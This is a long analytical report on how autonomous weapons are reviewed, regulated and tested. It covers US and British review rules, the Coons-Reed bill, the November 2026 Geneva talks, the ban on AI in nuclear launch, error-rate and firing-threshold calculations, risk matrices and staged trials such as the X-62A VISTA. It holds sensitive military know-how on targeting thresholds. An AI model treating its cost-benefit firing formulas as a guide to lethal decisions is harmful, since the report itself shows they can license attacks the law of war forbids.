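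The American senior review depends on whether a weapon is autonomous, while JSP 936 depends on whether it contains AI. British officials would therefore have to examine the gun's recognition model even if an operator selected every target, but a gun with only that mode would not need the American review. A gun that fires by itself under fixed rules is autonomous in American terms but might fall outside JSP 936. The British criterion seems better suited to the problem of evidence, because learned models are the hardest part to test. The American procedure is clearer about who must sign before anyone fields the weapon.

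### American rules in December 2026

The 2023 version of the directive may soon be replaced. According to the Arms Control Association, the president ordered a rewrite in a memorandum on AI in national security that he signed on 5 June 2026. No news organisation appears to have reported a new version by early December, three months after the reported deadline, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity. A programme starting now should follow the 2023 text and keep its raw test records, including the model version and the conditions of each trial, because a new directive may require different summaries of the same data.

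Under the April targeting doctrine that Bloomberg News described, AI may start actions while people monitor it. Doctrine guides how staffs plan and fight, and does not approve any weapon. But reviewers check before fielding whether doctrine allows operators to exercise judgment, so a change of doctrine can make old trials less relevant. If testers measured the munition's performance with operators who approved each target, the results would not show how well the same operators do when they only monitor.

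The gun has a faster route to approval. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the press release. The 10 days start only when the lawyers have the information they need, so the programme should have its test data ready before then. Reviewers must also reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions. Once a weapon has passed a safety review, reviewers may not demand another for the same setup and use unless a significant change has introduced a new danger. A second air base probably should not count as the same use, because much of the evidence for the gun comes from one base's surveyed arcs and air traffic.

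The press release also says that anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone weapon must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force. It mentions no such requirement for approvals, so denying a request takes more paperwork than approving one. These details may have changed since, because *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a reissue on 10 November, probably of the same memorandum.

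Congress may also write its own version of the senior reviews into law. As introduced in the Senate, the Coons-Reed bill sorts autonomous weapons into two levels. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The munition would clearly be Level 2, and so would the gun if the bill did not exempt it. The bill calls these "levels of human judgment", although it defines them by risk, and its review clause requires the same checks for both. The definition also misses the risk from weapons that work as designed and still kill the wrong people, such as the missile that correctly finds a radar on the roof of a school.

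The bill keeps two reviews, which it calls verifications, but gives the decision to fewer people. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone would verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development, and would verify it again before fielding, after consulting the Vice Chairman. The directive requires the Under Secretary for Policy's approval both times, but the bill does not. This is a loss, because the policy official has less of a stake in new technology. The bill's checklist before fielding also has no item for test results, which it leaves to the testing director.

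Each verification would be valid for three years and would also cover substantially similar variants. The directive's approvals never expire, whereas this time limit would eventually require a new review of even an unmodified munition, such as one whose targets had changed their camouflage. But three years is a long time in drone warfare, so the limit should supplement reviews triggered by changes rather than replace them.

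The bill's reviews cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. That could include the targeting software that worries Bondar and Mande, although an exception for systems that are not weapon systems may exclude much of it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, as the Arms Control Association describes it, adds useful requirements. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would give each programme evidence about rare errors that it could not gather alone. The association does not mention the two levels or the three-year limit, so the committee may have dropped them.

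None of this had become law by early December. The House passed its own defence authorisation bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a monthly briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An attempt to open debate on the Senate committee's bill had failed eight days earlier. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and leave most of the details to the department. Committee leaders were still working on a compromise after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* mentions a reported plan to attach the result to a must-pass funding bill. If Congress passes nothing before 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and the new Democratic majorities start again. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his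 provisions would probably return.

### Who would check the tests

Both the directive and the bill depend a good deal on the testing director's office, which exists to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. It oversees *operational testing*, in which ordinary military users try a weapon in realistic conditions against a simulated enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to fewer than fifty staff, and the two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported would come on top of that. An office that small could hardly ensure proper testing of every system the Senate bill would cover, perhaps dozens of weapons whose models change every few months.

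Even now, the office might not oversee the munition. Every such weapon needs testing, but the director approves test plans only for major acquisition programmes and others designated for oversight. A cheap munition could easily be neither. Its service would then plan the tests and judge the results. The services have experienced testers, but those testers answer to the leaders who want the weapon.

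The Senate bill would add another tester by authorising a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would have good access to real users, but also an obvious interest in finding that its weapons work. Anyone who relies on its tests should ask to see the raw records and whether someone outside the command had the power to fail the weapon.

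### Weapons that target people or behave unpredictably

Better testing cannot settle every dispute about these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict the rest.

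A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, or when and where. Yet the law expects that person to judge in advance whether the attack will hit a military target and how much civilian harm it may do. Nobody can judge this properly without being able to foresee the weapon's effects, which is the concern behind the ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Test results bear on this ban because measuring how a weapon behaves in a particular setting makes its effects there more predictable. Nobody has settled how much predictability is enough, and critics can fairly point out that no weapon is fully predictable in battle.

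A ban on targeting people is harder to overturn with test results. A tank is a military object and looks like one, but whether a soldier may lawfully attack a person depends on what the person is doing or which force he belongs to. The attack can become unlawful in a second if he surrenders or is badly wounded. A herdsman and a guerrilla who both carry rifles may look identical on camera. Soldiers make mistakes here too, but they can shout a warning, wait or ask someone. Testers could collect thousands of images of people surrendering without covering all the ways frightened people do it.

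A ban on targeting people would not cover the munition, because it targets vehicles, even though its strikes kill the crews. The distinction between people and vehicles is defensible, since a classifier can at least recognise what makes a tank a lawful target, but it does not protect a crew that is trying to surrender.

Some critics argue that even a weapon that never made a mistake would violate the dignity of those it killed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. On this view, a person should be killed in war only if a human who understands what killing means and could choose mercy has decided on it, which rules out a weapon that fires automatically when a score crosses a threshold.

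Soldiers have long killed people they never considered individually, with artillery, mines and bombs dropped through cloud, which is a difficulty for the dignity argument. Someone chose to shell a particular position, but a commander who sends an autonomous munition into a search area also makes a choice. The argument must therefore rest on the moment when the weapon selects one victim from several candidates. It seems strongest for weapons that target people, weaker for those that target vehicles, and almost irrelevant to guns that shoot at uncrewed drones.

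Another objection, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow made in *Killer Robots* (2007), is that nobody could fairly answer for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He argued that its programmers could not foresee what it would do, its commander would not have chosen the victim, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

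The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for the launch, as with any other weapon. The directive takes this approach, requiring those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. But blaming the commander is fair only if she knew what to expect. If the programme told her that the munition mistakes one tractor in a thousand for a tank, when the true figure in that terrain was one in twenty, much of the blame would belong to whoever produced or approved the wrong figure. Honest test records that name the person responsible for each claim narrow Sparrow's gap because they let particular people foresee the errors.

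Opponents of new treaties often say that existing law is enough. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to autonomous weapons, and an attack that breaks them is already illegal. Banning a whole type of weapon might also remove good designs along with bad ones. However, states have sometimes added specific rules to the general ones, as in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Existing law also leaves each state to review its own weapons, and such reviews have weaknesses.

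A more hopeful reply is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, and that it will not shoot out of fear or anger. A munition that hits one vehicle may also do far less damage than the artillery barrage a commander would otherwise order. This is a good argument where the facts support it, and anyone who makes it should have to compare the weapon with the realistic alternative. Even a favourable comparison would not answer the objection from dignity or the UN human rights office's warning, reported by A News, that armed groups and criminals may acquire weapons that target people.

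A programme should exclude people as a class of target from the start. Neither the gun nor the munition needs to target people, recognition is hardest with human targets, and both the ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to ban such targeting. The exclusion would need testing, for example by checking what the munition does when people are standing beside a tank.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

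The seventh review conference of the convention's 128 parties ended in Geneva on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the convention works by consensus, and the parties did not agree to them. Russia's procedural objections had earlier forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report.

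The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The group had already agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

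The convention is therefore unlikely to produce binding limits before late 2028, and a single party could still block them. Some observers told InfoCom that states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined that treaty, and they might well stay out of a new one. But American allies could join, so a programme that hopes to export the munition or use it alongside those allies has a reason to meet the likely terms.

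### Nuclear launch

The Coons-Reed bill would also bar the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allows it. The Senate committee's text also covers detonation, according to the Arms Control Association. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

It is hard to imagine what test evidence could justify this use. No country has ever faced a large nuclear attack, so there are no real examples for training or testing a model to recognise one. Simulated attacks only reflect their designers' guesses. Even a very low rate of false alarms would be too high for a system that runs all the time. One false alarm per million hours is about one every 114 years, which means roughly a 23 per cent chance of at least one within thirty years.

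However, the ban covers only the decision to launch. It would leave the Pentagon free to use AI to interpret the warning data that reach the president, or to help choose targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed a separate ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had set out a broader commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as for carrying it out. If a model wrongly reports incoming missiles and the president has only minutes to respond, the president will still make the decision, but with little more chance to check the warning than the Patriot crew had to check the label on their screen.

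## Stating what the system must do and how well

Directive 3000.09 sets no pass mark, so each programme has to write its own. "The munition reliably identifies armoured vehicles" is too vague, because the weapon's supporters could reconcile almost any trial result with it. A testable claim is specific enough that a sceptic could disprove it by trying the weapon on a range.

### The form of a testable claim

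Such a claim specifies the version of the system, its task, its operating envelope, the operator's role, the errors it may make and the confidence that the evidence must support. The *operating envelope* is the set of places, times, weather, target types and enemy measures for which the force has tested and approved the weapon. Here is a version for the munition, with illustrative numbers:

> Release 4.2 of the munition searches open desert in daylight and clear weather for working armoured vehicles, some of them under netting. It operates without its data link, and no operator can intervene. It must engage at least 90 per cent of the true targets it examines and no more than 0.25 per cent of the non-targets. Trials must support each figure with 95 per cent confidence.

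"Release 4.2" must specify one camera, one set of trained parameters and one firing threshold. Lowering the threshold usually raises the *detection rate*, which is the share of true targets examined that the system would engage. It also raises the *false-engagement rate*, which is the share of non-targets examined that the system would engage. If a programme quotes the two rates at different thresholds, the figures do not describe any single version of the system.

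The word "working" distinguishes usable tanks from burnt-out ones. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, so testers can't score a strike on a wreck unless someone has recorded beforehand whether the commander would want to hit it.

The confidence requirement reduces the chance that a munition passes by luck. Suppose that in a trial the munition would have engaged one of 400 non-targets, exactly the permitted 0.25 per cent. A munition with twice the permitted error rate would do at least that well in about four trials out of ten. If 95 per cent confidence is required, a munition whose true rate is over the limit has at most one chance in twenty of passing.

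The claim for the gun would have the same parts, plus a time by which it must fire. It would also need a separate error limit for aircraft with people aboard, because any overall error rate would mostly reflect errors involving birds.

### Where official guidance leaves the number blank

Two officials could both read the directive correctly and still disagree about whether the "sufficient confidence" it requires takes twenty trials or a thousand.

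A later passage requires tests to confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the programme in effect writes its own standard. The directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for every non-AI element of a weapon. For the AI elements, which are the hardest to test, the matching duty is vaguer and covers only the department's ethical principles and its plan for carrying them out.

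Newer documents have the same gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the directive's update, defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but leaves others to specify the requirement and the conditions. It also required agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI by early October, though some of them may be classified.

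Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose a common form for the argument in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Each programme would defend one top-level claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The written argument linking that claim to its evidence is an *assurance case*. The framework requires developers to set the criteria for accepting the case, but does not specify an acceptable level of performance or risk.

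The omission is reasonable, since no single number would suit both a jammer and a munition. But programmes then supply the missing number in different ways. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI programme and a conventional software programme through the Pentagon's software acquisition rules. They found that the controls specific to AI were scattered across supplementary documents, so programme offices relied on inconsistent local interpretation. Two munition programmes could therefore both report sufficient confidence based on very different evidence.

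### How rare targets change the result

Whether a limit of 2 per cent is strict enough depends on how many of the objects in the search area are targets. A sponsor might reasonably propose 2 per cent, since a classifier that meets it sounds good and a limit of 0.25 per cent may look excessively strict.

Suppose the munition examines 100 objects, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-engagement rate of 2 per cent. The commander cares most about the *positive predictive value*, the share of all engagements that are against true targets. If 50 of the objects are true targets, the munition would on average engage 45 of them and one of the 50 non-targets, so the value is 45 out of 46, or about 98 per cent. If only five are true targets, it would on average engage 4.5 of them and 1.9 of the 95 non-targets, and the value drops to about 70 per cent. If only one is a true target, most engagements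 would be against non-targets.

| True targets among 100 objects | True targets engaged | Non-targets engaged at 2% | Predictive value at 2% | Predictive value at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 1 | 98% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 70% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.98 | 31% | 78% |

The munition can strike only once, so these fractions are averages over many flights. The general formula, where s is the share of objects that are true targets, d the detection rate and f the false-engagement rate, is:

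positive predictive value = sd / (sd + (1 − s)f)

For 95 per cent of its engagements to be right, the munition can make at most one wrong engagement for every 19 right ones. If it correctly engages an average of 4.5 of the five targets among 100 objects, it can wrongly engage an average of about 0.24 (4.5 ÷ 19) of the 95 non-targets. Its false-engagement rate can therefore be no higher than about 0.25 per cent. The sponsor's limit of 2 per cent was eight times too high, so the munition's limit from here on is 0.25 per cent.

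Even this limit assumes that the targets are there. If the tanks left during the night, any strike will hit a non-target. Assuming independent errors, a munition that mistakes 2 per cent of non-targets for targets would have an 87 per cent chance of attacking something among 100 non-targets, and one with a 0.25 per cent error rate would still have a 22 per cent chance. The programme should therefore claim error rates, which it can measure, and tell commanders the lowest density of targets at which those rates are acceptable. It should not claim a predictive value alone, because that value also depends on where the enemy will be.

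The rate at which a classifier engages non-targets also depends on their mix. A classifier might engage 5 per cent of burnt-out hulks and 0.1 per cent of other non-targets. If hulks make up 3 per cent of the non-targets, its overall rate is just under 0.25 per cent and it passes. On an old battlefield where they make up 30 per cent, its rate would be nearly 1.6 per cent. A testable claim should state the mix that testers used and set separate limits for the kinds of non-target that matter most.

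The imbalance is even greater for the gun, because on most days no hostile drone comes near the base and every engagement would be false. During a raid, hostile drones might be a large share of the tracks. Switching on the automatic mode only once a raid has begun would therefore improve the predictive value without changing the model.

### When firing is worth the risk

The 95 per cent target was itself a choice, and a short calculation shows what it implies. Let p be the probability that a particular object is a true target. Let B be the benefit of engaging a true target rather than holding fire, and C the cost of engaging a non-target. Engaging brings an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile only if pB is larger than (1 − p)C. Rearranging gives the threshold for firing:

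p* = C / (B + C)

The probability of being right that should be required before an engagement is 50 per cent if a wrong engagement does as much harm as a right one does good, and 95 per cent if it does nineteen times as much. Anyone who asks for 95 per cent is in effect treating the harm of one wrong strike as equal to the benefit of nineteen right ones.

On those values, a munition that only just achieves 95 per cent does no net good. In twenty strikes, the nineteen correct ones would gain 19B and the wrong one would lose 19B. Because 95 per cent is only the break-even point, a programme that weighs a wrong strike nineteen times as heavily as a correct one should aim well above it.

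An average of 95 per cent can also hide bad individual decisions. The munition might attack many vehicles that are almost certainly tanks and a few shapes under netting that have only a 60 per cent chance of being tanks. The threshold applies to each object, so those shapes fail it. A classifier score of 0.95 can be treated as a p of 0.95 only if testers have checked that about 95 per cent of objects with that score are targets, using roughly the mix of objects that the munition will meet in use.

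B is the gain from firing now over holding fire, so it shrinks when little is lost by waiting. Suppose destroying a tank gains ten units and hitting a non-target loses ten. If this is the only chance to strike, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a second pass would destroy the tank four times out of five, firing now gains only two units and the threshold rises to 83 per cent. The munition can often circle, which is a reason for a high threshold. The gun often can't wait, so its B may be large when a drone is heading for a barracks.

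But the gun's wrong engagements differ too much in severity for one value of C. Say that stopping a drone gains one unit, shooting at a bird loses a tenth of a unit, and shooting down a transport aircraft loses 1,000. A track is 98 per cent likely to be a drone, 1.8 per cent a bird and 0.2 per cent a transport aircraft. Firing has an expected gain of 0.98 and an expected loss of about 2, nearly all of it from the aircraft, so the gun should hold fire even though the track is almost certainly hostile. If the base can rule out a transport aircraft by other means, the gun should clearly fire.

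### Why the law limits this calculation

The formula allows some attacks that the law of war forbids. If a target were valuable enough to make B nine times C, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, and the formula would permit attacking an object that was 90 per cent likely to be a civilian's lorry.

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The law weighs civilian harm against military advantage when judging incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, whereas the formula uses the same kind of weighing to decide whether to treat something as a target.

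The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its Law of War Manual has included a comparable presumption since its July 2023 revision. Commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The directive requires compliance with the law of war but does not restate this rule, so programme staff who read only the directive could miss it.

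The law allows some error, but it does not follow that it allows more when the target is more valuable. Defenders of the calculation can point out that no attacker is ever certain and that the law sets no percentage. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

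A sensible compromise is for lawyers to set a minimum probability for each kind of target, and for the programme to use the formula only to raise it. The munition would have to reach that minimum before attacking any vehicle, however much the commander wants to destroy the tank. The formula can set the threshold by itself when the gun is telling a drone from a bird, because the presumption has little bearing there, but not when the target might instead be an aircraft with people aboard.

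### The military's risk matrix

Safety engineers in the American armed forces have an older way to judge acceptable risk. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard that the directive cites, defines a *hazard* as a condition that can lead to harm and a *mishap* as an event in which the harm happens. Engineers give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, then look up its risk in a matrix. The matrix here rearranges one from a briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA).

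| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

A hazard coded 3D, for example, is marginal and remote, so its risk is medium. A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) explains that training and warnings cannot bring a hazard to this level. Telling commanders to keep the munition away from farms may therefore reduce the risk to farmers, but the programme cannot record the hazard as eliminated.

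The standard ranks representative data above judgment as a basis for choosing a probability level. Over an item's life, the usual bands put "probable" between 1 and 10 per cent, "occasional" between 0.1 and 1 per cent, "remote" between one in a million and one in a thousand, and "improbable" below one in a million. Because the "remote" band is so wide, two hazards in the same cell of the risk matrix can differ in probability by a factor of up to a thousand. According to an NDIA history of the standard, a committee chose the numbers. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work and appealed because it seemed unreachable.

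With five targets among 100 objects and the 0.25 per cent limit, about one in twenty of the munition's strikes hits a non-target. If those strikes kill people, the mishap is catastrophic and probable, which is a high risk on the matrix. If only a tenth of the non-targets struck are occupied, the mishap becomes occasional, but the risk is still high. Assuming again that wrong strikes kill, lowering the risk to serious would require fewer than one strike in a thousand to hit a non-target, which implies a false-engagement rate of about one in 21,000. A munition that fully met its claim would therefore still carry a high risk, which the service's acquisition executive must accept under the Pentagon's acquisition rules. Since 2007, that acceptance has had to come before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

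The result depends heavily on the unit of exposure. Suppose the gun would wrongly engage one approaching aircraft in a million. If 6,000 aircraft approach each year and the automatic mode runs all the time, the chance of at least one wrong engagement over ten years is about 6 per cent. Over the gun's life, the mishap counts as probable and the risk as high. Every probability in a claim should be labelled as per object, per flight or per year of service.

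The matrix also cannot distinguish one death from fifty, because it classes both as catastrophic. It was built for accidents, so it leaves out most of the harm from holding fire. Kapusta and colleagues partly correct this by widening "harm" to include damage to mission outcomes, so a missed drone would also count as a mishap.

The larger difficulty with a learned model is that nobody knows the probability until testers measure it. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis on the Pentagon's matrix, proposes replacing probability with a rating of how well safeguards work. The method avoids invented numbers and is a good way to find hazards caused by interactions between parts. It would not show a commander how often the munition attacks tractors, so it can supplement an error limit but not replace one.

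A looser official standard now also applies to the gun. The Pentagon's recent counter-drone memorandum, as reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to use interim or conditional approvals when tests support "low or manageable risk". The matrix has a low risk level but no manageable one. Without a stated error limit, "manageable" could come to mean whatever the tests showed, so a base that wants an interim approval should state the limit it is relying on.

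### Better than what?

Testers can check a fixed limit, such as 0.25 per cent, without measuring any other weapon, and the limit stays the same when budgets and commanders change. But it might exclude a munition that would hurt fewer civilians than the artillery now in use, or allow one that is worse than a patient crew with a good camera.

Requiring the weapon to be at least as good as a human crew, which many people would find more natural, depends on knowing the human error rate, and nobody has a good one for combat. To be comparable with the munition's error rate, it would have to be the share of non-targets a crew engages out of all those it examines. Armed forces investigate some wrong strikes, but they rarely record the times a crew looked at a tractor and correctly left it alone, so the total number of non-targets examined is unknown.

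The numerator, the count of wrong strikes, is also unreliable. Wrong strikes can go unnoticed when nobody visits the site, and the force that fired usually decides what to count. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017) and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. But that rate counts all strikes that killed civilians, including any that hit a correctly identified target and killed people nearby. The Pentagon's investigation of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Bloomberg News reported had killed an estimated 120 children, may establish what went wrong there, but it can't show how often crews make such mistakes.

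Data on friendly fire have the same defect. *Who Goes There* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) reports that about a quarter of the Americans killed in action in the 1991 Gulf War died from their own side's fire. That share of deaths does not show how often a gunner who looked at a friendly vehicle fired on it.

If the true human error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 per cent, a munition with a rate of 0.25 per cent might make a twelfth as many errors as a crew or two and a half times as many. A sponsor could then pass or fail the weapon by choosing the baseline. To prevent this, testers should put crews through the same trials as the machine, with the information and time they would have in combat, though volunteers on a range are less frightened and tired than soldiers in battle. Even if the error rates were equal, the pattern of errors would differ, because different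 crews make different mistakes, while a thousand munitions with the same model may all mistake the same new type of tractor for a tank.

The third standard requires the weapon to do better than the available alternative, which may be artillery, a munition with a relay aircraft to preserve its link, or no strike. This standard is closest to the choice a commander faces. The comparison should cover total harm, because a cheap and precise weapon may encourage more strikes. If 100 artillery strikes would each kill 0.5 civilians on average, and 1,000 munition strikes would each kill 0.1, the artillery would kill 50 civilians and the munitions 100. The standard is also easier to meet when the alternative is bad, since a weapon can do better than indiscriminate shelling and still be unacceptable.

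The U.S. Senate text of the Coons-Reed bill uses a comparison of this kind in subsection (d)(10), which exempts unmonitored weapons that the Secretary of Defense finds "safer and more reliable" than supervised ones. The comparison includes only supervised alternatives that the Pentagon has already verified for the same use under the bill, so artillery and ordinary crewed aircraft would normally fall outside it. If no supervised munition had been verified, it is unclear what the new weapon would be compared with.

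The clause does not define "safer" or specify for whom. A supervised munition that aborts when jamming cuts its link is less reliable as a weapon, but it may be safer for everyone in the search area. Requiring both reliability and safety therefore offers protection, provided that the Secretary measures them separately. The clause sets no margin or confidence level, so a slight advantage in a small trial could be enough.

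The munition should first have to meet a fixed limit, and then cause less total harm than the best alternative the commander actually has. Matching a crew's performance in the same trials is useful supporting evidence, but it is too uncertain to be the pass mark. For the gun, the obvious alternative is the same gun with an operator selecting each target. The automatic mode should not be allowed to exceed its separate limit for crewed aircraft, however many more drones it stops.

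## Arranging the evidence in stages

The claim is that the munition will engage at most one in 400 non-targets. No single trial could support that figure in conditions that resemble battle. A simulation can run millions of scenes, but nobody knows beforehand how closely its tanks resemble real ones. Flights over real tanks are more convincing, but a test range has a limited number of vehicles, and testers can't control the weather.

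A programme therefore has to combine several kinds of test, and their order matters because some of them can kill people. Programmes usually start with tests in which a mistake harms nobody, and give the weapon more authority only when the results support it.

### Seven stages

The seven stages in this table are a synthesis of published guidance, not an official procedure. Much of the content comes from two U.S. Department of Defense documents, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). In *shadow operation*, the system runs in real conditions and records what it would have done, but cannot cause an engagement.

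| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Authority granted | Exit test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded data and simulation | A testable claim, and test data that the developers have never seen | None | The model meets every error limit on the unseen data | Retrain the model or narrow the claim |
| 2. Range trials with the weapon inert | Stage 1 results for the same release | To track and select targets on a closed range, without firing | Error rates meet the limits and match the predictions, and every safeguard works | Correct the simulation and run it again |
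| 3. Live fire on a range | Inert results, and a working way to abort | To fire at empty targets on a cleared range | The weapon hits what it selected and breaks off when it should | Inert trials |
| 4. Shadow operation | Live-fire results, and a way to establish what each object really was | To observe real surroundings, with firing disabled | The engagements it would have made meet the limits | Recorded data, with the new cases added |
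| 5. Operator approval of each engagement | Shadow results, a legal review and trained operators | To propose targets, and to fire only at those an operator selects | Operators catch wrong proposals in time, and the proposals meet the limits without their help | Shadow operation |
| 6. Supervised autonomous fire within a fixed place, time and target class | Proof that operator approval is too slow, and senior approval or a documented exemption | To select targets and fire within those limits while an operator can stop it | The weapon stays within its limits for a set period, and operators stop errors that testers stage | Operator approval |
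| 7. A wider envelope, changed one condition at a time | The record so far, and new tests of the changed condition | The same authority, with one condition changed | The weapon meets the original error limits in the new condition | The last approved envelope |

The programme should write each stage's exit test, including the number of errors it will tolerate, before the stage begins. It should also keep the fallback ready for use, because a base can't really fall back from automatic fire if its crews have forgotten how to select targets themselves.

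The guidebook recommends replacing the traditional "waterfall" of separate tests with a continuum in which the different kinds of testing overlap. This is good advice for the testing itself. Simulation should continue while the gun is in shadow operation, because every odd track the gun records can become a new simulated case. But clear boundaries are useful between the stages in the table, because the stages limit what the weapon may do, including whether it may fire without an operator's approval.

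Engineers should test a retrained model on recorded data again, though they need not repeat every test. If they have changed only the classifier, the evidence that the warhead arms correctly still holds, but they need new evidence about how the system classifies tractors.

### What each stage adds

Each stage tests an assumption that the previous one did not. Results on recorded images apply to the weapon only if its own camera produces similar images. Inert flights test this with the real camera, which vibrates and collects dust. The manual also tells testers to consider that engineers may have compressed the model to fit a small onboard computer, which can change its outputs.

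Testers use live fire to check whether the weapon behaves the same way when it shoots. The gun's recoil shakes its camera, and pieces of the first drone it hits may appear on radar as new objects. Testers also have to show that the munition can break off a real dive at full speed and close to the ground.

A test range is still a controlled setting where the staff know what every vehicle is. In shadow operation, the gun would track the airfield's actual traffic and birds with its firing circuit disconnected. The munition would destroy itself in an attack, so its sponsor could put the same camera, computer and model on a reusable drone and record which vehicles the munition would have struck.

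The operator-approval stage tests the weapon with real crews, who may be tired or busy with something else. It also yields evidence about autonomous fire, because each wrong proposal is an engagement the weapon might have made by itself. The programme should therefore count proposals as well as shots. If it counted only shots, a careful crew could make a poor classifier look excellent by rejecting its wrong proposals, and the classifier's errors would stay hidden until the weapon fired without approval.

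The later stages are more realistic but produce far fewer examples, so combining the results of all the stages can hide a problem. Suppose the model wrongly engages 1,000 of a million simulated non-targets, a rate of 0.1 per cent, and then eight of the 1,900 it examines in inert flights on the range, a rate of 0.42 per cent. The combined rate is still about 0.1 per cent, so the munition appears to pass easily. But if its true error rate on the range were 0.1 per cent, the chance of eight or more errors in 1,900 examples would be less than one in a thousand. The simulation is probably wrong about something. The guidebook recommends finding and repairing the flaw, then running the large simulated batch again. Until then, the programme should go by the range result.

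### An AI-flown fighter

Testing of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, is one of the best-documented staged programmes. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Much of the early work was part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It put AI agents, trained models that fly the aircraft, into practice dogfights.

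The agents began in simulators, where one beat a human pilot in all five matches. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this agent had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Its wins are therefore weak evidence of how an agent that has to obey those rules would perform.

Machine-learning agents first controlled the real aircraft in December 2022, according to DefenseScoop (2024). By February 2023, an agent had flown it for more than 17 hours, according to ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, as saying that live flight raised no major problems but differed somewhat from the simulations, as was to be expected.

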